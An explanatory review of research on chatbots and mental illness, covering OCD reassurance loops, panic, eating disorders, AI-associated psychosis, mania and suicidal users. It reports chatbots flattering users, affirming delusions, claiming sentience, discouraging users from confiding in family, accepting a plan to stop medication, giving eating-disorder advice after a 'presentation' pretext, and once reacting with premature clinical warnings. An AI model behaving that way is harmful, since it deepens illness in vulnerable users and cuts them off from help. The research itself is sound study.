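Exposure and response prevention is the psychological treatment for OCD with the most evidence. The patient deliberately faces something that sets off the obsession and then refrains from the compulsion. The woman might drive the same road at dusk and not ask anyone about it afterwards. She predicts that she won't be able to stand the evening, or that the police will come. The evening is unpleasant, but the police don't come, and by bedtime she is thinking about something else.

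On current accounts, exposure builds a memory of safety that competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. The memory forms when she notices that what happened differed from what she expected, and she has to stay uncertain long enough to notice this. If her husband reassures her after two minutes, she learns only that she could ask him for reassurance.

Zaboski and colleagues call the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning needs "therapeutic friction". How much friction a person meets depends on how quickly an answer comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the fear, what it takes to get, and how often it is available. A husband creates plenty of friction without trying, because he falls asleep, gets irritated and admits he doesn't know. ChatGPT answers at 3 am, addresses the exact bump and road the person is worried about, and will write another version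 if the first doesn't feel right.

A chatbot's sycophancy can also cause harm. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. An agreeable chatbot might soothingly go through the remote possibilities, which could make the person think the question deserved serious investigation.

Zaboski and colleagues point out that a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same harm, and that a chatbot that hedges more should do less. Because ChatGPT is updated, two patients who used it in the same month may have had different experiences.

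### One question from two people

A teaching case from SODP, a digital psychiatry society, describes a 17-year-old with OCD who fears skin cancer, often inspects his skin and keeps asking for reassurance about his health. Suppose a boy like him and a classmate without OCD both ask a chatbot, "I've got a small brown mole on my arm. Could it be cancer?"

A good reply would explain that most moles are harmless, that a doctor should check any mole that is new, bleeding or changing in size, shape or colour, and that nobody can rule out cancer from a description. The classmate looks at his arm, sees the mole he has always had, and goes to bed.

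The boy with OCD gets the same reply and feels better for ten minutes, but he now has a list of things to check, such as whether the mole's colour has changed. He compares photographs, then asks whether indoor lighting can make a mole look darker, then how much darker would matter. The chatbot answers every question accurately. By midnight he has asked 25 questions, although a dermatologist examined the mole last month.

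The first reply was right for both boys, because the chatbot had no way to tell them apart and keeping the warning signs of cancer from a stranger would be dangerous. By the fifth question the pattern is visible, and a better reply might be: "You've asked about this mole several times tonight, and you mentioned that a dermatologist checked it last month. I don't think another answer from me would settle it for long. If something has changed since then, it's worth ringing the clinic in the morning. If not, could you leave the question open and go back to what you were doing?"

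That reply leaves a route to a doctor and doesn't promise that the mole is harmless. It could still be a mistake, because someone nursing a sick parent may also ask 25 health questions in an evening and would find the suggestion insulting. A flat refusal would be worse, since a frightened teenager could take it as a sign of bad news. If the boy opens a new chat, the chatbot may have no record of the earlier questions.

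### How strong is the evidence on OCD?

Therapists noticed compulsive chatbot use before researchers studied it. In *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025), a newspaper column reposted by QOSHE, the psychologist and OCD specialist Lisa Levine said she was concerned about clients who used ChatGPT compulsively.

For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI to carry out a compulsion, by seeking reassurance, confessing something or having it make a decision. Many knew this was a compulsion and asked other members how to stop. One had switched from asking friends for reassurance to asking ChatGPT, and suspected that the friends now thought the OCD had improved. Another found ChatGPT harder to resist than Google because it responded to the details of each worry. Some got reassurance without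 looking for it, from the AI answers that appear above search results.

One person posted that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another reported that AI had encouraged compulsions. A few people said AI reassurance got them out of a spiral.

The posts Barkhuff studied show people seeking reassurance from chatbots in the way the theory predicts. They can't establish Barkhuff's conclusion that generative AI in its current form harms people with OCD, because they came from a keyword search of one forum, a single researcher sorted them, and nobody measured anyone's symptoms before and after. The larger Reddit analysis by Aghakhani and Rezapour is consistent with these posts. Reassurance-seeking made up 7.6% of the uses people described and was among those that attracted more negative comments. People who compared the AI with human therapy often judged it worse.

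*Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* (Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with 24 adults who reported a diagnosis of OCD. Most of their accounts concerned search engines, social media and phone apps. One participant felt better on finding an answer online, but then "my brain goes into more and more and more possibilities", and the search usually ended with a message to the doctor. For others, this cycle subsided once they found a source they trusted.

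*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same interviews, quotes a participant who said that treating OCD like ordinary anxiety "just makes it a lot worse". Many people with OCD have no diagnosis, and someone who tells ChatGPT only that they feel anxious will probably get the soothing that suits ordinary anxiety.

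Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that exposure therapy relies on. Their argument is theoretical, and they treat it as a set of predictions to test. If they are right, chatbots may already be distorting trials of OCD treatment, because a patient who fails to improve may have been asking ChatGPT for reassurance after every exposure exercise.

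They also suggest treating chatbot use like any other compulsion. A patient might begin by allowing one question with no follow-ups, later make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and then make them without it. No trial has tested these steps. Patients can also instruct a chatbot to decline reassurance, but it won't always do so, and a patient who is distressed enough can open a new session. Some may start repeatedly checking that the instruction still works.

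Taking the chatbot away could also do harm. Someone with both ADHD and OCD might need ChatGPT to start an expenses claim, but also ask it eleven times whether she filled in the form honestly. Zaboski and colleagues propose telling such uses apart by how the person knows when to stop. Help with a task ends when the task is done, whereas reassurance ends when it feels right. By that test, she should keep using ChatGPT to start the claim and work on the reassurance-seeking. They also see a place for chatbots within treatment, for example to rehearse what to do when an urge comes between sessions.

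### Panic and constant worry

Reassurance can maintain other anxiety disorders in much the same way. People with panic disorder have repeated, unexpected attacks of intense fear, and they worry about the next one. A racing heart feels like a heart attack, so they check their pulse and ask for help. They feel relieved, but they also become more watchful.

Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026), in *Can I Trust My Body?*, studied the first author's own use of ChatGPT over three years of panic disorder. He had 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He sorted 792 of its replies by their main purpose:

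| Main purpose of the reply | Replies |
|---|---|
| Explain a symptom | 207 |
| Check whether he needed outside help | 155 |
| Reassure him | 114 |
| Urge him to stop checking | 97 |
| Suggest something to do | 63 |

The remaining replies had no single clear purpose or fitted none of these. ChatGPT therefore tried to interrupt the cycle nearly as often as it reassured him, which is not what one would expect from a tireless comforter. But it tended to interrupt late. In one episode he sent a blood-pressure reading and ChatGPT told him that a single reading didn't establish an emergency. He kept measuring, and when he wrote that the reading was "finally" normal, ChatGPT asked him to stop. He revealed only then that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour.

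The count covers ChatGPT's advice but doesn't show whether he followed it. Some advice was no use to him at the time, such as a breathing exercise he couldn't manage when he thought he was dying. Over the three years he became less afraid of his prescribed medication and less likely to phone friends or family during an attack. He also had medication, a counsellor and a psychiatrist, and he did all the coding himself, so we can't tell from the study how much of this was due to ChatGPT.

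Generalised anxiety disorder involves persistent worry about many things, so the questions are more varied. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient in her mid-twenties, called Hailey, who also had depression. She began using ChatGPT for customer emails in 2024 because her boss recommended it. Two years later she used it for about 90% of her professional emails. She would ask whether a draft sounded aggressive, change it and ask, "How about now?" She also asked whether a new partner was losing interest and whether a graduate school should have replied by now.

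Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its replies. When one reply opened with a warning that it would be hard to read, she trusted it more, but then asked whether ChatGPT was just saying that. Her request for bluntness had made the reassurance more convincing. She used to write essays easily but now said, "I just stare at the screen and can't write a sentence." On reflection, she thought she had lost confidence more than ability.

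Hailey's is a single case without standard measures, and it can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. She had long doubted herself and sought reassurance from other people. Nagata and colleagues cite a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. That fits Hailey's history better than the idea that the chatbot made a calm person anxious, though it doesn't rule out that the chatbot kept her anxiety going.

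### Social anxiety: rehearsing or avoiding

People with social anxiety fear that others will judge them, so a listener that doesn't judge has obvious appeal. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Reddit users in ChatGPT's first year described it as a safe space and used it to draft messages for difficult conversations. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 mental-health clinicians, who mostly agreed that a chatbot clients saw as non-judgemental could help them engage. One had watched an autistic boy with social anxiety "blossom" when they used a chatbot together in the therapy room, and thought it offered a less intense social experience that he could build on. The clinicians also tended to agree that clients might rely on chatbots too much.

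A chatbot can also do harm by helping someone avoid what they fear. Like reassurance, avoidance brings immediate relief but keeps the person from finding out how the feared event would have gone. Suppose a man dreads phoning his dentist. If he practises the call with ChatGPT twice, with ChatGPT playing an impatient receptionist the second time, and then phones, the practice has helped him face his fear. If ChatGPT instead writes an email that spares him the call, he gets his appointment but will dread the next call just as much. If he practises twelve times and still doesn't phone, the practice has become another way to avoid the call.

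The email might still be the right choice on a day when he has toothache. Over a year, it matters whether he makes more calls or fewer. The trials of generative chatbots measured anxiety with questionnaires, which don't record how many calls someone makes.

### When ordinary health advice is dangerous

Eating disorders include bulimia, binge-eating disorder and anorexia, in which people restrict what they eat and fear gaining weight. Advice to eat less, track food, weigh yourself regularly and exercise more is common, and a doctor might give it to a patient whose weight is affecting his heart. For someone with anorexia, these habits are part of the illness. Treatment usually aims for regular meals and less counting of food, so a plan that encourages restraint works against it, and praise for following the plan adds to the problem.

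Numbers can have this effect even without advice. One participant with OCD in Occhino-Moede and colleagues' study stopped using a food-tracking app after spending a long time making each entry as accurate as possible. The participant thought a paper diary would have been less of a problem because it doesn't display a running total against a target.

Someone with an eating disorder may not mention it, and may not believe they have one. If they say only "I want to be healthier", that doesn't distinguish them from anyone else.

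The best-known failure involved Tessa, a chatbot made for this group that taught body-image exercises. Tessa began as a scripted program, and in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder it slightly reduced their concerns about weight and shape. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, announced that it would close its telephone helpline but continued to offer Tessa. At the end of May, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her advice on losing weight. A psychologist who tried it got similar replies, and the charity took Tessa offline.

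Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a generative AI feature, so Tessa no longer gave only the replies its designers had written. The trial result was sound, but the trial had tested a different program from the one people were using in 2023. The advice Maxwell received would have been normal in a weight-loss app.

Since then, tests of general-purpose chatbots have given very different results depending on the questions asked. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT for harmful help with eating disorders, self-harm and drugs. The group judged more than half of 1,200 replies harmful, and ChatGPT sometimes answered after first refusing if the researcher said the request was for a presentation. The questions were deliberately hostile, and OpenAI has since replaced the models tested.

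In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on 19 short case descriptions, covering conditions such as anorexia, bulimia, binge-eating disorder, OCD and several anxiety disorders. Each case was put in the words of a clinician, a relative or the person affected. The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of replies to relatives and patients. They were sometimes more guarded with patients than with clinicians. When asked an open question about what to do about binge-eating disorder, they recommended the only drug that US regulators have approved for it in 92% of replies to clinicians but 18% of replies to patients. When asked directly about medication, they named the drug to patients 79% of the time. Therabot reduced eating-disorder concerns, but staff were reading its messages.

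The 95% figure is reassuring about people who describe their illness and ask what would help. It is weak evidence about a teenager with anorexia who asks for a healthy meal plan, because every case description in the audit stated the problem plainly. The audit also used only single messages, so it couldn't detect someone asking the same question 25 times. Advice to see a professional doesn't always solve the problem either, because for some people with OCD, messaging the doctor is the last step of the compulsion.

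These replies are harmful because of how they fit the person's condition. A reviewer who read any one of the replies about the mole would find it accurate, kind and suitably cautious. To see the problem, the reviewer would need to know about the OCD, the dermatologist's appointment or the other 24 questions. Without that background, the reviewer would probably give the lowest mark for helpfulness to the reply that declined to answer yet again. Some newer tests do give the model or the reviewer this kind of background.

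## What happens when the user has psychosis or bipolar disorder?

A chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it and adding to it. Most people this seems to have happened to were already ill or becoming ill, and there is little evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Several models released since late 2025 respond to delusional messages more safely than GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind many of the reported cases, but others still affirm delusions.

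Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. In the cases linked to chatbots, it mostly takes the form of delusions, which are beliefs a person holds despite any evidence against them. Psychosis occurs in schizophrenia, a long-term illness, and in some episodes of bipolar disorder, which involves periods of depression and mania. Someone in a manic episode has far more energy than usual, sleeps very little and may make grand plans or spend recklessly.

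The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, describe three recurring beliefs: that the user has a spiritual mission or has uncovered a hidden truth, that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and that it loves the user back. They prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots are the cause.

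### How a conversation feeds a delusion

Suppose a student is up late with an overdue essay when a song on the radio repeats a phrase he has just typed. He asks a chatbot whether it could mean something. A friend would probably laugh and tell him to go to bed. A sycophantic chatbot calls it a striking coincidence and asks whether he has noticed others. Now that he is looking for them, he lists three. The chatbot connects them with a theme that hadn't occurred to him and suggests a name for it.

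The user started with an odd feeling and now has a theory, partly written by the chatbot. He stays up until 4 a.m. working on it. After three short nights he is jumpier and sees more coincidences, which he types into the chat. His sister says he looks exhausted and is talking strangely, so he asks the chatbot why she can't see what he sees. If it answers that some people aren't ready to see it, he has a reason to stop confiding in the person most likely to talk him out of the theory.

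That student is invented, but researchers have recorded replies much like these. In a test described in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro warned a simulated user that family members would "respond with fear, not understanding" if they heard about his discoveries. Au Yeung and colleagues contrast chatbots with social media. A social media feed can supply ready-made conspiracy theories, whereas a chatbot user shapes each reply, and the reply then shapes the user's next thought.

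Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger arises when a vulnerable person intensively uses a model that flatters them and makes things up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people.

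Practical help can also do damage during mania. Many people with ADHD value a chatbot that turns a vague intention into a first step. A woman in a manic episode who decides at 3 am to resign and open a chain of restaurants could get the same help, starting with a resignation letter. The effort of carrying out a bad idea gives people time to drop it, and the chatbot removes some of that effort. The late hour wouldn't show that she was manic, because someone with ADHD may also be awake at 3 am, absorbed in a new plan and well.

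### Do chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it or attract people who have it?

Chatbots might bring on psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that has already begun. Or people who are becoming ill might talk to chatbots more, because they are awake at night, avoiding their friends and looking for an explanation. More than one of these can be true of the same person. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how the person would have fared without the chatbot, which no study so far can show.

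Researchers searched the medical records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US between December 2022 and April 2026. They classed 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, was the subject of the delusions in 21%, and had rarely set off new symptoms.

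Of those 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a generative chatbot. This difference may not mean that chatbots cause psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages turn to AI because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, the illness came first and the chatbot made it worse. The percentages are also based on only about 17 people in one group and 8 in the other.

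Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The study covered 40 months, 23 of them after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. GPT-4o's sycophancy may explain the excess, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis in the news may have started asking patients about chatbot use.

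Danish psychiatrists searched more broadly, looking for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region from September 2022 to June 2025. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, while mania and ADHD-related symptoms each accounted for fewer than five. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the senior researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the records contain only what staff wrote down. He had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, but two of his co-authors judged the notes.

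Both searches show that clinicians are seeing such cases. Neither gives a reliable rate, because staff did not ask every patient about chatbots, and neither can establish that a chatbot caused anyone's decline.

Case reports show more about the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks after he started antipsychotic medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions came before this heavy use, so the chatbot probably didn't start them, though it may have helped keep them going. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors and not the main cause.

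Chat logs contain the conversations themselves, which medical records leave out. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had, by their own or others' account, caused them psychological harm. GPT-4o was the chatbot in 81% of the chats. The researchers used another model to label every message, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample.

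Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence," one chatbot wrote. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became far more likely to express it too, and conversations containing such messages lasted more than twice as long.

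In the logs, chatbots agree with delusions and add to them, as in the student's story. We can't tell from these logs how often this happens, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm. The researchers also had no logs from satisfied users for comparison, and those might contain a lot of flattery too.

The most quoted figure is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues note that this is roughly 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, and that nobody outside the company has validated the estimate.

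The estimate measures how often signs of illness appear in conversations, whatever caused them. More than 80 million people worldwide live with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026). That is about 1% of the world's population. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had one of these illnesses, that would be 8 million people, and it would not be surprising for 560,000 to show signs in a given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

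*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard agrees that a causal link is hard to prove but thinks researchers know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems right as a precaution, because a person who already has one of these illnesses needs to know if a chatbot might make it worse, regardless of whether chatbots can also make healthy people ill.

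### Are newer models safer?

In August 2025, Elaine Shen's team sent each of three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that suggested psychosis and 79 ordinary ones of similar length. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies blind (*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, Psychiatric News, 2026). In one example, ChatGPT answered a paranoid message about a husband by offering to help "spot the clues" (The Washington Times, 2026).

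*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that, with GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users, the odds of a worse rating were 9 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones. They were 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 43 times as high with the free version. The paper's main analysis, which compared all three versions together, put the free version's figure at 26. The margins of error are wide enough that the gap between the two paid models could be chance.

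The clinicians rated replies but did not write any, so the test can't show whether a therapist would have done better. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which models responded less safely than clinicians to delusional content. Shen's team also judged each message separately, whereas a delusion usually develops over a long exchange.

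In the 404 Media report, a simulated user called Lee, who believed that the world was a computer simulation, talked to five models for up to 116 turns. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best and became more careful as the conversation went on. When Lee thought about stopping medication, GPT-4o accepted that mood stabilisers dulled Lee's perception of the simulation and suggested keeping a log while off them. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to the family, GPT-5.2 declined and offered to draft one about having frightening thoughts and needing help.

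For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. Their fictional user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually becomes psychotic, with the AI itself as part of the delusion. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of three companies:

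| Model | First day it treated the messages as a mental-health problem | Days on which it advised less or no chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |

In every pair, the newer model detected the problem sooner, but GPT-5.1 Instant never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. Instead, it offered itself as a source of support, which could keep an isolated person talking to it.

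A model can also react too soon. On day 3, when the user had described only mild odd experiences, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the messages as a clinical problem and told the user to stop the conversation. Someone who is just tired and a little spooked might find that insulting and not mention such experiences again. We can't tell from this study whether an early warning would have helped, because the fictional user was scripted to get worse whatever the model replied.

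In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had reported harm and had a range of models write the next reply. Every model produced less delusional and sycophantic content than the original logs, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals. The researchers had picked conversations that went badly, so a second attempt by almost any model would look better. Results did not improve steadily with newer or larger models.

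GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it received more of the earlier conversation, whereas GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's conversation grew longer. This may be because GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations in which another chatbot had already gone along with the delusion, though Moore and colleagues found that the earlier replies did not fully explain the effect. OpenAI and Google supported *DelusionEval*.

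No published test appears to cover the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer. One promising remedy is for the AI to adjust its replies to a running score of delusion-related language in the user's messages. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of long conversations, delusion-related language escalated much less when the AI did this.

### What people with these illnesses may gain

In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. The records showed signs of harm in 38 patients, but staff are probably more likely to write down a delusion about ChatGPT than its help with a practical task.

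The patients had many different diagnoses. The trials of Therabot and attexis excluded people with psychosis. No study appears to have measured whether general-purpose chatbots help people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia track their mood or prepare for appointments.

Chatbots might help people with bipolar disorder track their symptoms. For example, a man who writes down his mood and hours of sleep every night could ask a chatbot to summarise six weeks of notes in half a page for his psychiatrist. The summary might show that his sleep had fallen from seven hours to four in the past fortnight, which he hadn't noticed. A mistake in the summary would do limited harm, because he still has his notes and the psychiatrist can ask him about them.

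Using a chatbot to check an interpretation is riskier. A woman with schizophrenia who hears laughter on the stairs could ask, "What are some ordinary reasons for neighbours to laugh?" and get useful answers. If she asks, "How can I prove my neighbours are mocking me?", a sycophantic chatbot might help her look for evidence. She is more likely to ask the second question as she becomes ill, so the chatbot is least reliable when she most needs a second opinion. While she is well, she could decide whom to ask instead. The clinicians in the substance-induced case suggest discussing with patients a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis.

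Some users may already want a less agreeable chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for comfort or advice. Most already had professional care, and the most common reason they gave for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. Participants ranked honesty above warmth. The sample covered a range of conditions, so the preference may not hold for someone who is manic and sure of being right.

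A chatbot that notices early signs could also get people to a clinic sooner. Someone who believes they are receiving coded messages may well tell a chatbot about them, even if they would never phone a clinic. Sterna and colleagues cite research in which psychotherapy before a first full episode substantially reduced how many people developed psychosis.

### The Lines lawsuit

Michael Lines, a Californian man with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in early July 2026. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he claims that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and drove him deeper into his delusions. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represent him, call it the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's impact on disabled people.

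According to So's account of the suit, Lines began by asking ChatGPT about weightlifting and nutrition. He alleges that during a manic episode in 2025, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and at times posed as God. He had told it his diagnosis and medication. The suit claims that ChatGPT used this information to draw him further into the conversation, did not direct him to a doctor or a crisis line, and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Paramedics found him unconscious and revived him. No court had tested these claims when So reported them. Lines wants damages and an order requiring safeguards.

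The suit quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Moore and colleagues report that in August 2025 OpenAI described changes to make ChatGPT more empathic, refer people to crisis hotlines and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. They also note that chatbot companies often deny designing their products to maximise the time people spend on them, and Lines accuses OpenAI of something close to that.

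The disability claim depends on how ChatGPT responded to his diagnosis. His chat logs could show whether its replies changed after he disclosed it. It would be harder to tell from them how the episode would have gone without ChatGPT, because people in manic episodes came to believe they were Jesus long before chatbots existed.

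## What do people with suicidal thoughts gain and risk?

People with suicidal thoughts report about as much benefit from chatbots as other people with mental health problems do, but also more harmful replies and more reliance on chatbots. The best evidence comes from one survey of 202 Americans, which can't show whether chatbots make anyone more or less likely to attempt suicide. Anyone having such thoughts now can call or text 988 in the US, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

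### How many people tell ChatGPT?

About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI warns that the estimate may change as its methods improve, and that its detection system flags some conversations wrongly. Because these conversations are rare, even a tiny error rate could inflate the estimate. Wrongly flagging one in every 2,000 users would account for 400,000 people, a third of the estimate. The system probably also misses people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, so the true number could be higher or lower.

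Like OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, this figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is the cause. About 12.8 million US adults, roughly one in 20, seriously considered suicide in 2023, according to figures cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

### The people in the survey

Varadarajan and colleagues, whose participants ranked honesty above warmth, first used software to search 3.3 million Reddit posts from 33 communities. They kept 2,008 that resembled sample sentences about both AI use and severe distress. They used 230 of these to draw up a list of 27 themes, such as turning to AI because other people are hard to trust. When three of the researchers labelled the same posts separately, they often chose different themes, so the list is a poor basis for counting how often each theme occurs. The researchers did use it to develop questions for a larger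 group.

They recruited that group through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the past year, participants had used a chatbot for emotional support and had also experienced suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, received emergency or inpatient mental health care, or had symptoms of a diagnosed condition.

Just over half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts, ranging from wishing not to wake up to thinking about killing themselves. Twenty-one people had stayed in a psychiatric ward. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Many were the kind of people the Therabot trial excluded.

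### Why people tell a chatbot instead of a person

Participants could tick as many reasons as they liked for turning to AI:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
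| Thought the problem was not serious enough | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The fears could be very practical. One participant worried that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's if a hospital admitted them.

The list included more reasons about other people than about access to care, which may have skewed the results. But not wanting to burden others was also the most common answer when participants had to name their single most important reason (17.8%).

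Ajmani and colleagues found a more even split among reasons. They collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Fear of judgement was mentioned by 33%, having no professional or friend available at the time by 32%, and fear of being a burden by 26%. Participants described their reasons in their own words. Many had low incomes, so lack of access may have mattered more to them.

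The fear of being a burden matters because, according to one psychological theory, believing that others would be better off without you contributes to wanting to die. People can talk to a chatbot without worrying anyone, but someone who always does that instead of talking to a friend may never find out that the friend would have been glad to help. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. Those experiments were not about suicidal crises, and some people are right that their family would react badly.

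NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and none of them knew how much danger she was in. Her story can't show whether she would have told someone without a chatbot, since people also hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed.

Most people with suicidal thoughts may still prefer a human. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would go for help with such thoughts, and found that they were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends, family or professionals. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, which admitted only people who had already used AI for support, so their results describe chatbot users and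 not everyone with suicidal thoughts.

### Similar benefits, more harm

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 74.8% of participants said the support they got was helpful or relieving often or very often. Harmful or destabilising experiences were reported often or very often by 3.0%, about six people.

The researchers then compared participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year with those who had not. The two groups reported similar benefits, such as feeling calmer, but the first group scored higher on every measure of cost:

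| Reported more by people with suicidal thoughts | Effect size (d) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-facilitating replies | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| Harmful or destabilising experiences | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Attachment to a particular AI or character | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.64 |
| Judging themselves for using AI | 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.62 |
| Feeling worse, more alone or less safe afterwards | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.56 |

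A reply counted as harm-facilitating if it encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. An effect size of 0.57 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with suicidal thoughts would have had more of these replies about two times in three, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

A company that looked only at average satisfaction would miss this difference. The benefits were similar but may not have been equal, because with about 100 people in each group the researchers could easily have overlooked a small gap.

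Participants with suicidal thoughts also had a need that the chatbot met less reliably. Two thirds said it was very or extremely important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Among all participants who rated this so highly, 61% said AI helped with it often or almost every time. That is a substantial benefit if their accounts are accurate, but the other 42 people reported less frequent help.

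### Does more use explain the harm?

Over half of the participants (54.0%) had received at least one harm-facilitating reply. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had been in a psychiatric ward.

The ward patients also belong to one of the other two groups, so the figures are not three separate steps on a scale. The last percentage is 19 of 21 people, and the true share among similar patients could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

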